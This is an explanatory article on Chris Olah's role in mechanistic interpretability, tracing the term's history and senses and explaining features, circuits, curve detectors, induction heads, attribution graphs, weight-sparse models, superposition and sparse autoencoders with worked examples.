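# Chris Olah's influence on mechanistic interpretability and its vocabulary

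## The term "mechanistic interpretability" and how its meaning changed

Chris Olah is a machine learning researcher who studies the inner workings of artificial neural networks, the systems behind modern image recognition and chatbots. He worked at Google Brain, then started the interpretability team at OpenAI, and later co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained network does what it does. Olah named one branch of it *mechanistic interpretability*, and he and his co-authors supplied much of the vocabulary now used in that branch. Dario Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive and therefore not a neutral source, counts him among the first to try systematically to open the "black box".

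### Neural networks and why they are hard to read

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts out a single number, its activation. In the vision networks that Olah first studied, the neuron outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the activation is

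a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0 has an activation of 2 when its inputs are 3 and 4, and an activation of 0 when they are 3 and 7. An earlier neuron excites a later one through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative weight. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the first inputs are pixel values and the last outputs are scores for labels such as "beagle".

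Language models use a different design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. Its layers contain neurons roughly like those just described, along with *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

An automatic training procedure sets a neural network's weights by running examples through the network, measuring the error and repeatedly adjusting every weight to reduce it. Engineers can therefore look up any weight and record any activation without knowing what it is for. As Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights*, the hard part is finding out what the numbers represent. The quantity of numbers adds to the difficulty. InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah's group at OpenAI studied, has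 around 10,000 neurons, which Distill, the online journal that published the work, called a scale "that a group effort could attack". *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a philosophical paper, describes current networks as having millions or even billions of learned parameters.

### Saliency maps and the motive for a new name

When Olah began this work, most interpretability research in computer vision had a more modest aim. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term and the people who use it, describes a field that worked mostly on image classification and interpreted models mostly with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered to a decision. The usual method calculates, for each pixel, how much the network's score for a label such as "beagle" would change if that pixel changed very slightly, and colours the pixel accordingly. Ideally, the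 resulting picture has a bright patch over the dog.

Such a map shows where in the image the score came from, but not how the network got from those pixels to the score. Worse, some maps hardly seemed to depend on the network at all. Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same picture. Saphra and Wiegreffe list half a dozen other critical papers from those years.

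Olah explained his motive in two social media posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint. Shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saliency maps had made the colleague lose patience with the whole subject. Olah wanted a label that would get such people to take a second look. At OpenAI he used it for his team's goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms.

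This is a recollection from some six years later, but documents from 2020 fit it well. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for that year's CVPR, the main computer vision conference, Olah (2020) asked whether one can reverse engineer a neural network and added that interpretability research generally does not aim to. So the name had a persuasive purpose from the start, which was to separate one programme from another with a poor reputation, and a precise definition came later.

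### Where the phrase first appears

The first public use of the term is usually traced to the Circuits thread, a series of articles on InceptionV1 that Distill ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it there in their paper, and in their slides for a talk about the paper they date the first use to March 2020, when the first article appeared.

The text of that article does not support the date. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that networks consist of understandable features joined into circuits, and that similar ones form in different networks, but it never used the words "mechanistic interpretability". The closest wording is in the note on author contributions at the end, which records that Olah began trying to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" in 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote those words as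 the aim of the article, although the words describe Olah's work two years earlier. The term "mechanistic interpretability" is also missing from the front page of the thread, the CVPR slides and *Visualizing Weights*.

Olah used the term twice in autumn 2021, in the interpretability section of a call for AI alignment research proposals from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He argued that "mechanistic interpretability can surface unanticipated concerns" in current models and asked for proposals on scaling it up. An earlier printed use may well exist, perhaps in one of the other Distill articles. The term was certainly in circulation by then. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used it without explanation in his response, *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, written no later than 5 November 2021. He wrote that he was more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability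 than he had been four years earlier, and credited Olah with championing it in the meantime.

Other researchers also used "mechanistic" and related words. The title of a 2018 news item from CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, suggests that alignment researchers were discussing "mechanistic transparency" by June of that year. Filan returned to the idea in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, where he said mechanistic transparency was the type of transparency that excited him most. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) also occasionally referred to a network's "mechanisms". Olah can claim credit for pairing "mechanistic" with "interpretability" and, much more important, for the research that made other people want to use the term.

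### The comparison with a compiled program

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published in December 2021 by Nelson Elhage, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic, gave the first explicit definition. As Saphra and Wiegreffe quote it, mechanistic interpretability means "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", much as a programmer might work back from a complicated binary to readable source code. A compiler translates a program into a binary, which keeps all the instructions but loses the variable names and comments that made them intelligible to people.

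Olah developed this comparison over several years. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to a 2015 post on his blog that likened networks to functional programs. The 2020 CVPR slides contain a mock code listing in which variables with names like "is_curve" and "is_dog" are all set to question marks. The slides then give a two-step procedure, which is to understand the neurons correctly and then understand the weights that connect them. In January 2021, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) described their work in *Curve Circuits* as reverse engineering an algorithm from a network's weights. A week later, Olah's article *Visualizing Weights* introduced the comparison to a compiled binary. In it, the weights are the compiled instructions and the neurons are roughly the registers or variables. Pictures of what makes each neuron respond serve as variable names, like the ones an engineer has to invent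 when reverse engineering someone else's program. By the time he wrote his text for Open Philanthropy, Olah was also using the comparison to make an argument about safety. Programmers catch problems they did not think to test for by reading the code, but nobody can do that with a network until its weights have been made readable.

Neel Nanda, who worked with Olah at Anthropic before moving to Google DeepMind, compared mechanistic interpretability with reverse engineering software in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. He found them closely alike, down to the habit of learning the fingerprints of a behaviour in a small case and then scanning a large one for them, though he warned that he was biased because he already thought about the work this way. An important difference is that a compiled program once had source code to recover, while a trained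 network never did, so whether it contains a human-readable algorithm is an empirical question. *Curve Circuits* gives evidence from one family of neurons in one vision model that networks sometimes do, since a hand-written set of curve-detecting neurons behaved much like the learned ones.

### Four senses of the term

By 2024 people were using "mechanistic interpretability" so loosely that both newcomers and experienced researchers kept asking what it meant. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted its uses into four senses, two about methods and two about people.

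In the *narrow technical* sense, mechanistic interpretability is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a neural network. These mechanisms are functions that turn some of the network's internal quantities into others, and so explain all or part of how it gets from input to output. The induction head is one example. A language model given the text "ABABA" predicts "B", and in 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic explained this by attention heads that work together to find an earlier "A" and attend to whatever followed it. The narrow technical sense excludes purely correlational results. For example, Kevin Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that the attention patterns of BERT, a Google language model, line up with grammatical relations, but this does not establish that the model uses them.

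The *broad technical* sense includes any description of a model's internals, so the BERT result counts. It excludes methods that test only behaviour, such as CheckList, by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in which researchers give a model prepared inputs and check its answers. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shift from the narrow sense to the broad one may have been inevitable, because nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting its parts, and because the 2021 definition did not restrict the methods used.

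Under the *narrow cultural* sense, research is mechanistic if it comes from the community that grew up around the Circuits articles and the alignment forums. Oddly, Nanda's widely read 2022 guide classed activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, the paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues to which he credited the technique. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to find out whether the output changes. ROME used it to locate and edit facts in a language model. Nanda offered no strict definition in the guide, writing that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Jacob Andreas, who works on language at MIT and is outside that community, reached a similar view with less sympathy. The difference seemed to him mainly one of "the authors' social network".

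The *broad cultural* sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. It again includes ROME, as well as saliency maps, which Olah had wanted to distinguish his work from. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the mechanistic community had by then adopted gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps.

### The complaint from language researchers, and the reply

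The cultural senses of the term have a partly bitter history. When Olah's group turned from vision to language in 2021, NLP researchers were already working on interpretability. Since about 2016 they had been using *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. They had also tied single neurons to sentiment and syntax, and had often checked such findings by intervening on the neuron and watching the output. Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018, and the field's main conference gave interpretability its own track in 2020.

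Many of them felt that the newcomers had not read any of this. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected the public complaints, including Andreas's remark about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that an otherwise important paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues ignored five years of work on its topic. He was not criticizing anything by Olah, so the charge was against a whole community and does not apply equally to everyone in it. It is most convincing where the dates can be checked, as with activation patching. Nanda credited the technique to ROME in 2022, but two groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

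Researchers who do not know the older field's work may fail to credit it, and they are also liable to repeat its mistakes with newer tools. That field had learned, for instance, that a badly designed probe can appear to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the old objections to probes also apply to the current methods for reading features out of language models.

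They defend the newcomers on two grounds. The first is that the approach was "crucial and novel" within computer vision, where it began. *Visualizing Weights* similarly says that mapping the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms was, to its authors' knowledge, new to the circuits project. Even in language, the work on induction heads went further than earlier studies, which had described heads one at a time, by explaining how pairs of heads interact. The second is that the movement brought people and money. Charities connected to effective altruism gave millions in grants. When Sasha Rush of Cornell asked students who had not yet started a PhD what excited them most, the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability. Many NLP researchers have since adopted the label for their own work.

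The novelty claim seems right for vision but only partly right for language. Money explains why the older field accepted the word, but it doesn't show that the complaint was mistaken. Some of the neglect was also unintentional, because until the middle of 2023 most of the new work appeared on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers did not know it existed. Saphra was publishing in the older field by 2019, so the history is a participant's account, though she and Wiegreffe discussed it with both Olah and Nanda.

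### The word in 2025 and 2026

In one of the 2024 posts, Olah acknowledged that the name had become "an umbrella term for a variety of other things". Formal definitions changed more slowly than usage. The 2024 call for a workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, still referred to reverse engineering a network's algorithms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long review of the field by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, defined the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms that underlie networks' capabilities. The review treats reverse engineering as a method for achieving this, which begins with breaking the network into parts.

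Google DeepMind's interpretability team later gave a looser definition in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where it also announced a turn away from fully reverse engineering models. The team used "mechanistic" to mean only that the work is about a model's weights and activations, and "interpretability" to mean that it helps someone understand or explain behaviour. This is Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical sense of the term, which the team adopted deliberately while noting that the field had no consensus on the definition.

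Geiger, Aaron Mueller and their respective colleagues have instead argued for a definition even stricter than the narrow technical one, under which an explanation must follow the whole causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not qualify on their own, because one would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting "B". As of 2024 this definition had not caught on, and it was never likely to, because it excludes one of the best-known results in the field.

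By 2026 the meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" had changed so much that a forum post, *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, explained the old usage for people reading the older literature. According to the post, the original meaning is now called "ambitious mech interp", and what people now call "mech interp" used to be called "transparency techniques". A writer in 2022 who promised that mechanistic interpretability would catch a deceptive model therefore probably meant reverse engineering the model's computation, which is much harder than finding some useful signal in its activations. The post's cut-off is a little too sharp, since Nanda was already defining the field by its feel in 2022. The post describes the change as reasonable, but one commenter wanted to reserve "mechanistic" for the study of mechanisms, with Olah's curve detectors as the model case, and to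 use plain "interpretability" for everything else. When the commenter asked whether people really used the word for linear probes, which the commenter said had nothing to do with mechanisms, someone confirmed that they did and linked to the posters from that year's ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

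## Features and circuits

The curve detectors that the commenter presented as the model case come from a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues, *Zoom In*. *Zoom In* makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, which Olah and colleagues named universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different models trained for different tasks. They held that researchers can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits.

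The format imitates three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, "turned out to be horribly wrong". Olah and his co-authors called their own claims "deliberately speculative" and thought a strong version was worth stating even if it might also prove wrong. They acknowledged that others had already suggested similar claims about features and universality. Li, Yosinski and colleagues, for example, had asked in 2015 whether different networks learn the same representations.

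### What the two words mean

In machine learning, a feature was traditionally any property of the data that a model takes as input, and "feature learning" meant that a network works out useful properties for itself. Neuroscientists used "feature detector" for a cell that responds to one kind of stimulus, such as an edge at a certain angle. In *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic paper that Olah co-wrote, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say their usage comes from both traditions. "Circuit" was already a standard word in neuroscience and in systems biology, which studies, for example, how genes switch one another on and off. Nick Cammarata, the second author of *Zoom In*, made the connection to systems biology, and the group also took the term "circuit motif", meaning a recurring wiring pattern, from that field.

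Olah's group gave both words a more exact meaning. On a given input, the n neurons of a layer have activations a = (a₁, …, aₙ), which one can treat as a point in n-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space. If the unit vector d points in that direction, the strength of the feature is the dot product

a·d = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

If two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and d = (0.6, 0.8), the feature's strength is 5. With d = (1, 0), the strength is 3, the activation of the first neuron. A single neuron is therefore the special case in which d lies along one axis. *Zoom In* deals mostly with single neurons, but it already needed the broader definition because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

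A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them. If the matrix W contains the weights from one layer to the next, the connection from a feature d₁ in the earlier layer to a feature d₂ in the later one has the weight d₁Wd₂ᵀ, which anyone with a copy of the network can calculate. When both features are single neurons, this is the weight between them.

"Feature" is hard to define precisely. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as any scalar function of the input, so every direction counts as one, even if it means nothing to anybody. *Zoom In* also makes the stronger claim that networks typically contain *meaningful* features, which respond to a property that someone can put into words. Deciding which features are meaningful therefore involves human judgement. Olah and his co-authors admitted that researchers had no clear language for distinguishing an object detector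 from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". Five years later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which Olah co-authored, still described its notion of a feature as fuzzy. The paper defended this by saying that the notion is evolving as the tools improve, in a field still looking for the right abstractions. Perhaps a better defence is that researchers can test what a particular neuron detects without a general definition, as the Circuits articles did at great length for curves.

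### The curve detector

In a layer of InceptionV1 called mixed3b, ten neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The network was trained only to label whole images, not to detect curves. Olah's group chose curve detectors as a test case because they fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepted, and detectors for ears or cars, which many researchers doubted.

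*Zoom In* offers seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) develops several of them in detail. Four arguments concern what the neurons respond to. First, in feature visualization, a program repeatedly adjusts an image to raise a neuron's activation, and the result is reliably a curve. This is causal evidence, since the program adds only what excites the neuron. Second, the photographs that most excite a curve neuron contain curves at the expected angle, while those that excite it moderately contain flatter or tilted curves. Third, artificial drawings give finer control, and simple drawn curves raised one neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Fourth, when the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation became active.

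The photographs produced the least clear result. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. His labels matched strong activations well, but weak activations were far more common, and many of the images that caused them did not look like curves to him. When the researchers weighted activations by strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and when they looked again, they found subtle curves in many of the rejected images. They also found the neurons fragile, since a barely visible change to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

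The other three arguments come from the weights. The main inputs to a curve detector are simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each of these to the curve detector, with one weight for each nearby position where the simpler detector might respond. For a simpler curve detector of the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc and the weights around them are negative or close to zero, so the grid is a template in the shape of the curve. Suppose, for illustration, that the five positions on the arc have weight 1 and the other twenty have weight −0.2. A curve that activates the simpler detector at exactly the five arc positions adds 5 to the curve detector's input. A line that shares two positions with the arc and covers three others adds 1.4, and a texture that activates the simpler detector everywhere adds 1. Simpler detectors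 for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way inhibits the curve detector.

This reading is slightly simplified, because the published grids combine two successive operations and leave out the step between them that sets negative values to zero. The authors also did not understand the role of many smaller weights. The next layer is still consistent with this reading, since neurons there that take input from curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.

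*Curve Circuits* provides the last argument by describing an artificial imitation of the network's curve detectors. According to Olah's 2020 slides, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying the trained values. This is a demanding test because hand-set neurons will not detect curves if a necessary step is missing, while the same gap in a written explanation could go unnoticed. The artificial neurons behaved like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but lacked their tolerance of colour and texture. The test shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, but showing that the network uses something like it requires examining the actual weights.

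Later work found that the list of ten neurons was incomplete. *Curve Detectors* had noted two large gaps in the orientations these neurons cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which can detect features that do not line up with single neurons, to find more curve detectors that filled such gaps. This supports defining features as directions and is evidence against looking for them one neuron at a time.

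### Larger circuits and the problem of scope

The curve circuit in *Zoom In* spans two layers, and another circuit, which recognises dog heads, spans four. The network builds one pathway for heads that face left and a mirror-image pathway for heads that face right, each inhibiting the other, and then joins them in neurons that respond to both. Olah and his co-authors were surprised that training had produced this structure, because a neuron that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler. Researchers can test predictions based on circuits of this kind. When Olah's team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right.

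Olah and his co-authors conceded that each circuit explains very little, and described this as a drawback of rigour. They hoped that researchers could eventually break down statements about a whole model into statements about circuits. By mid-2020 the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", and had covered about 80% of the early layers. The curve family alone had taken months instead of the expected week. According to *Curve Detectors*, a glance is usually enough to learn a family's main function, and the months went into details. That may be so, but full reverse engineering needs those details, and Olah stated in his slides that no one yet understood any non-trivial network.

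### How far universality holds

Universality had the weakest support of the three claims, and "Zoom In" called the evidence for it anecdotal. Olah and his colleagues had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several vision networks of different designs, including AlexNet and VGG19. A few such low-level features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. Earlier studies had found correlated neurons in different networks, but correlation doesn't show that two neurons detect the same feature, since a fur detector and a dog detector would also correlate. A proper test would have to find the same features across several layers of many models, and then show that the same weights connect them.

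Olah's slides also mention contrary evidence, that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to learn meaningful features. According to *Zoom In*, if universality were mostly false, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these "stop changing every year". If universality were true in the strongest sense, they could compile something like a periodic table of visual features.

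### Induction heads

When Olah's group moved to language models, it kept the word "circuit" but changed what a circuit was made of. The best-known circuit it found in a language model consists of two attention heads. The group found it in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no ordinary neurons. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits Olah with spotting it first.

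An attention head compares a *query* from the current position in the text with a *key* from each earlier position. It then copies information, the *value*, from the positions that match best. Suppose that the text so far is A B … A and the model has to predict the next token. The circuit works in three steps:

1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and records that this token was A.
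2. At the second A, a head in a later layer (the *induction head*) looks for a position whose preceding token was A. Its query matches the key at B, because that key now contains the record.
3. The induction head copies B forward, which makes the model more likely to predict B.

The procedure works for any A and B, even random tokens. It needs two layers because the key at B would contain nothing about the previous token without the record from the earlier head.

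In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of the text. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, and tracked 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, it rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models showed no such rise and formed no induction heads.

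So far this is only a correlation, and "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" notes that a third factor could cause both changes. The researchers therefore tested for causation in two ways. First, they altered the architecture so that each key could mix in information from the previous token, which allows a single layer to form induction heads. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Second, they disabled attention heads one at a time in small models, more than 50,000 times in all. In the models without neurons, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. The researchers considered this strong causal evidence for those models, but only suggestive evidence for small models with neurons.

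They had no such experiments for their large models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, so they relied on the matching timing and on striking examples, such as an induction head that attended to the corresponding words across English, French and German. They also changed the definition of an induction head. They could read the mechanism from the weights in the tiny models, but in larger ones they identified induction heads by how the heads behaved on repeated random text.

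Later experiments have weakened this proposal as it applies to large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) disabled different kinds of heads and measured how well models performed a task after seeing a few examples of it. The heads that mattered most were *function vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task, and few of these were also induction heads. Olsson and her co-authors had deliberately chosen a broader measure than success on such tasks, so the two studies do not directly conflict. But most people use "in-context learning" to mean learning from a few examples, and induction heads do not seem to be the main cause of that.

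Induction heads are also the best evidence for universality in language models, though they support only part of the claim. They appeared in every model deep enough to form them. But in OpenAI's GPT-2, Olsson and her co-authors saw signs of a different mechanism, in which the earlier head passes on the *position* of the previous A and the induction head shifts it forward by one. So different networks can perform the same function through different circuits.

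### Attribution graphs

In 2025 Anthropic returned to studying circuits made of features. Since most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things, Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder* to replace them. It reproduces the neurons' output using a much larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. An *attribution graph* then shows, for one prompt, which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

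Lindsey and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using 30 million features. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also contribute to "Austin" directly. To check this in the model itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

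The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. On a smaller test model, the substitute model on its own chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, in a sample that excluded the easiest tokens. For each graph, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret them. The method also takes attention patterns as given. It traces the information that heads move between positions but doesn't explain why the heads attend where they do, which is half of what makes an induction head interesting.

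Several other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. In a joint review on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, reported that these versions reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma 2, a small Google model, also goes from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, which is modest further support for universality. A deeper limitation, according to the review, is that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but the graphs break this up into what looks like a table of separate cases. In terms of Olah's comparison with software, an attribution graph is a record of one run of the program, whereas a circuit in the sense of *Zoom In* was supposed to be part of the code.

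### Sparse circuits

OpenAI tried the opposite approach, training models whose circuits are simple to begin with. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the model as they could while it could still do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall performance.

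One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another detects which kind it is. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its kind to the end. The model still did the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuit.

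A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a harder test. It estimates how deeply the brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected failure from a circuit is the kind of falsifiable result *Zoom In* had called for.

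However, the researchers fully worked through circuits for only three tasks, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took about a day's work. In OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), they acknowledged that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. As a possible solution, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations, but the results are preliminary.

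A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually. This is not true of ordinary models, where one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

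## Superposition and monosemanticity

Polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, make it hard to understand a network one neuron at a time. Olah and colleagues found the best-known example in one of InceptionV1's later layers, a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization showed that it detects whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and they saw nothing that these had in common. Olah's group called neurons with a single meaning "pure", and his later papers at Anthropic replaced that term with *monosemantic*.

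Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can consider individually.

Another finding in *Zoom In* suggested why some neurons are polysemantic. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes instead to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Because the network mixed the two after it already had a clean car detector, Olah and his co-authors concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". They named the phenomenon *superposition* and suggested that the network does it to save neurons. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. Geometry also helps, because an n-dimensional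 space has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many almost perpendicular ones.

People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemanticity is something researchers observe, while superposition is one possible explanation of it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only two features, "dog" along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "car" along (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron responds to both dogs and cars, so it is polysemantic. But the two directions are perpendicular, and the layer has no superposition because that requires more features than neurons.

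Both the idea of superposition and this use of the word predate the work of Olah's group. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2018), Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. They showed that the senses of an ambiguous word lie "in linear superposition" in its embedding. For example, the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of one vector for clothing, one for drawn matches and so on. They could recover these parts by sparse coding, which is closely related to the method Anthropic later used. The more general point that a network's concepts need not line up with single neurons goes back at least to Paul Smolensky's work in 1986, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* credits. *Zoom In* added a claimed example of superposition inside a working vision model and a reason why the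 network would use it.

### The toy model

One example in one network could not show when superposition happens. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with Olah as corresponding author, therefore built a network small enough to understand completely. It receives a list x of n feature values, compresses it into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and tries to rebuild the original:

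x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature, and b is a list of constants learned in training. The training procedure minimises the total error

I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

averaged over many inputs. The number Iᵢ is the *importance* of feature i, or how much an error in it costs. *Sparsity* is the probability that a feature is absent, with a value of zero, on any given input.

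Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does much the same when most features are present most of the time, but as features become sparse, it starts to store more of them than it has dimensions. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features at zero sparsity, four at 80% (as two pairs of opposite directions) and all five at 90% (as the corners of a pentagon). Whether a feature gets its own dimension, shares one or is dropped depends on its sparsity and importance, and changes between these outcomes can be abrupt. Larger toy models arranged their features in triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes.

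In the pentagon example, the features are labelled A to E in order, and each is either absent (0) or present (1). Every feature vector has a squared length of 1.447, and every constant in b is −0.447. The dot product of two neighbouring vectors, 72° apart, is then 0.447, and that of two non-neighbours, 144° apart, is −1.171. If only A is present, its own reading is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and the readings for its neighbours are 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. The other two readings are negative, and the ReLU turns them into 0, so the network recovers all five feature values exactly from two numbers.

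| Present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme fails when two features are present at once. If they are neighbours, they reinforce each other and both read too high. If they are not, the error is worse, because they cancel each other out and the absent feature between them seems to be present. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in only about one input in 1,000, which is a small drawback for three extra features. If each is present half the time, they coincide in 81% of inputs, which makes the pentagon useless.

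This proves that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but not that it occurs in real networks. The toy model's compressed layer also has no neurons in the usual sense, because nothing there sets negative values to zero, though another version in the same paper does have them. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they were studying the superposition "we suspect might exist in real neural networks", and that their best check was whether the toy models' predictions agreed with what researchers had observed about polysemantic neurons. The case for superposition in real networks therefore rested partly on the cat and car examples.

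### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition does occur, looking at neurons is the wrong way to find features, and researchers need a way to unmix them. The tool that Anthropic chose is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. Given a list of activations a, it computes

f = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Df + c

The first line is the encoder. It produces a list f that is usually much longer than a, with one entry for each item in a dictionary of candidate features. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as a sum of dictionary directions, the columns of D, weighted by the entries of f. Training minimises

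‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of D must keep a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the sparsity penalty by shrinking f and scaling up D, without making f any sparser.

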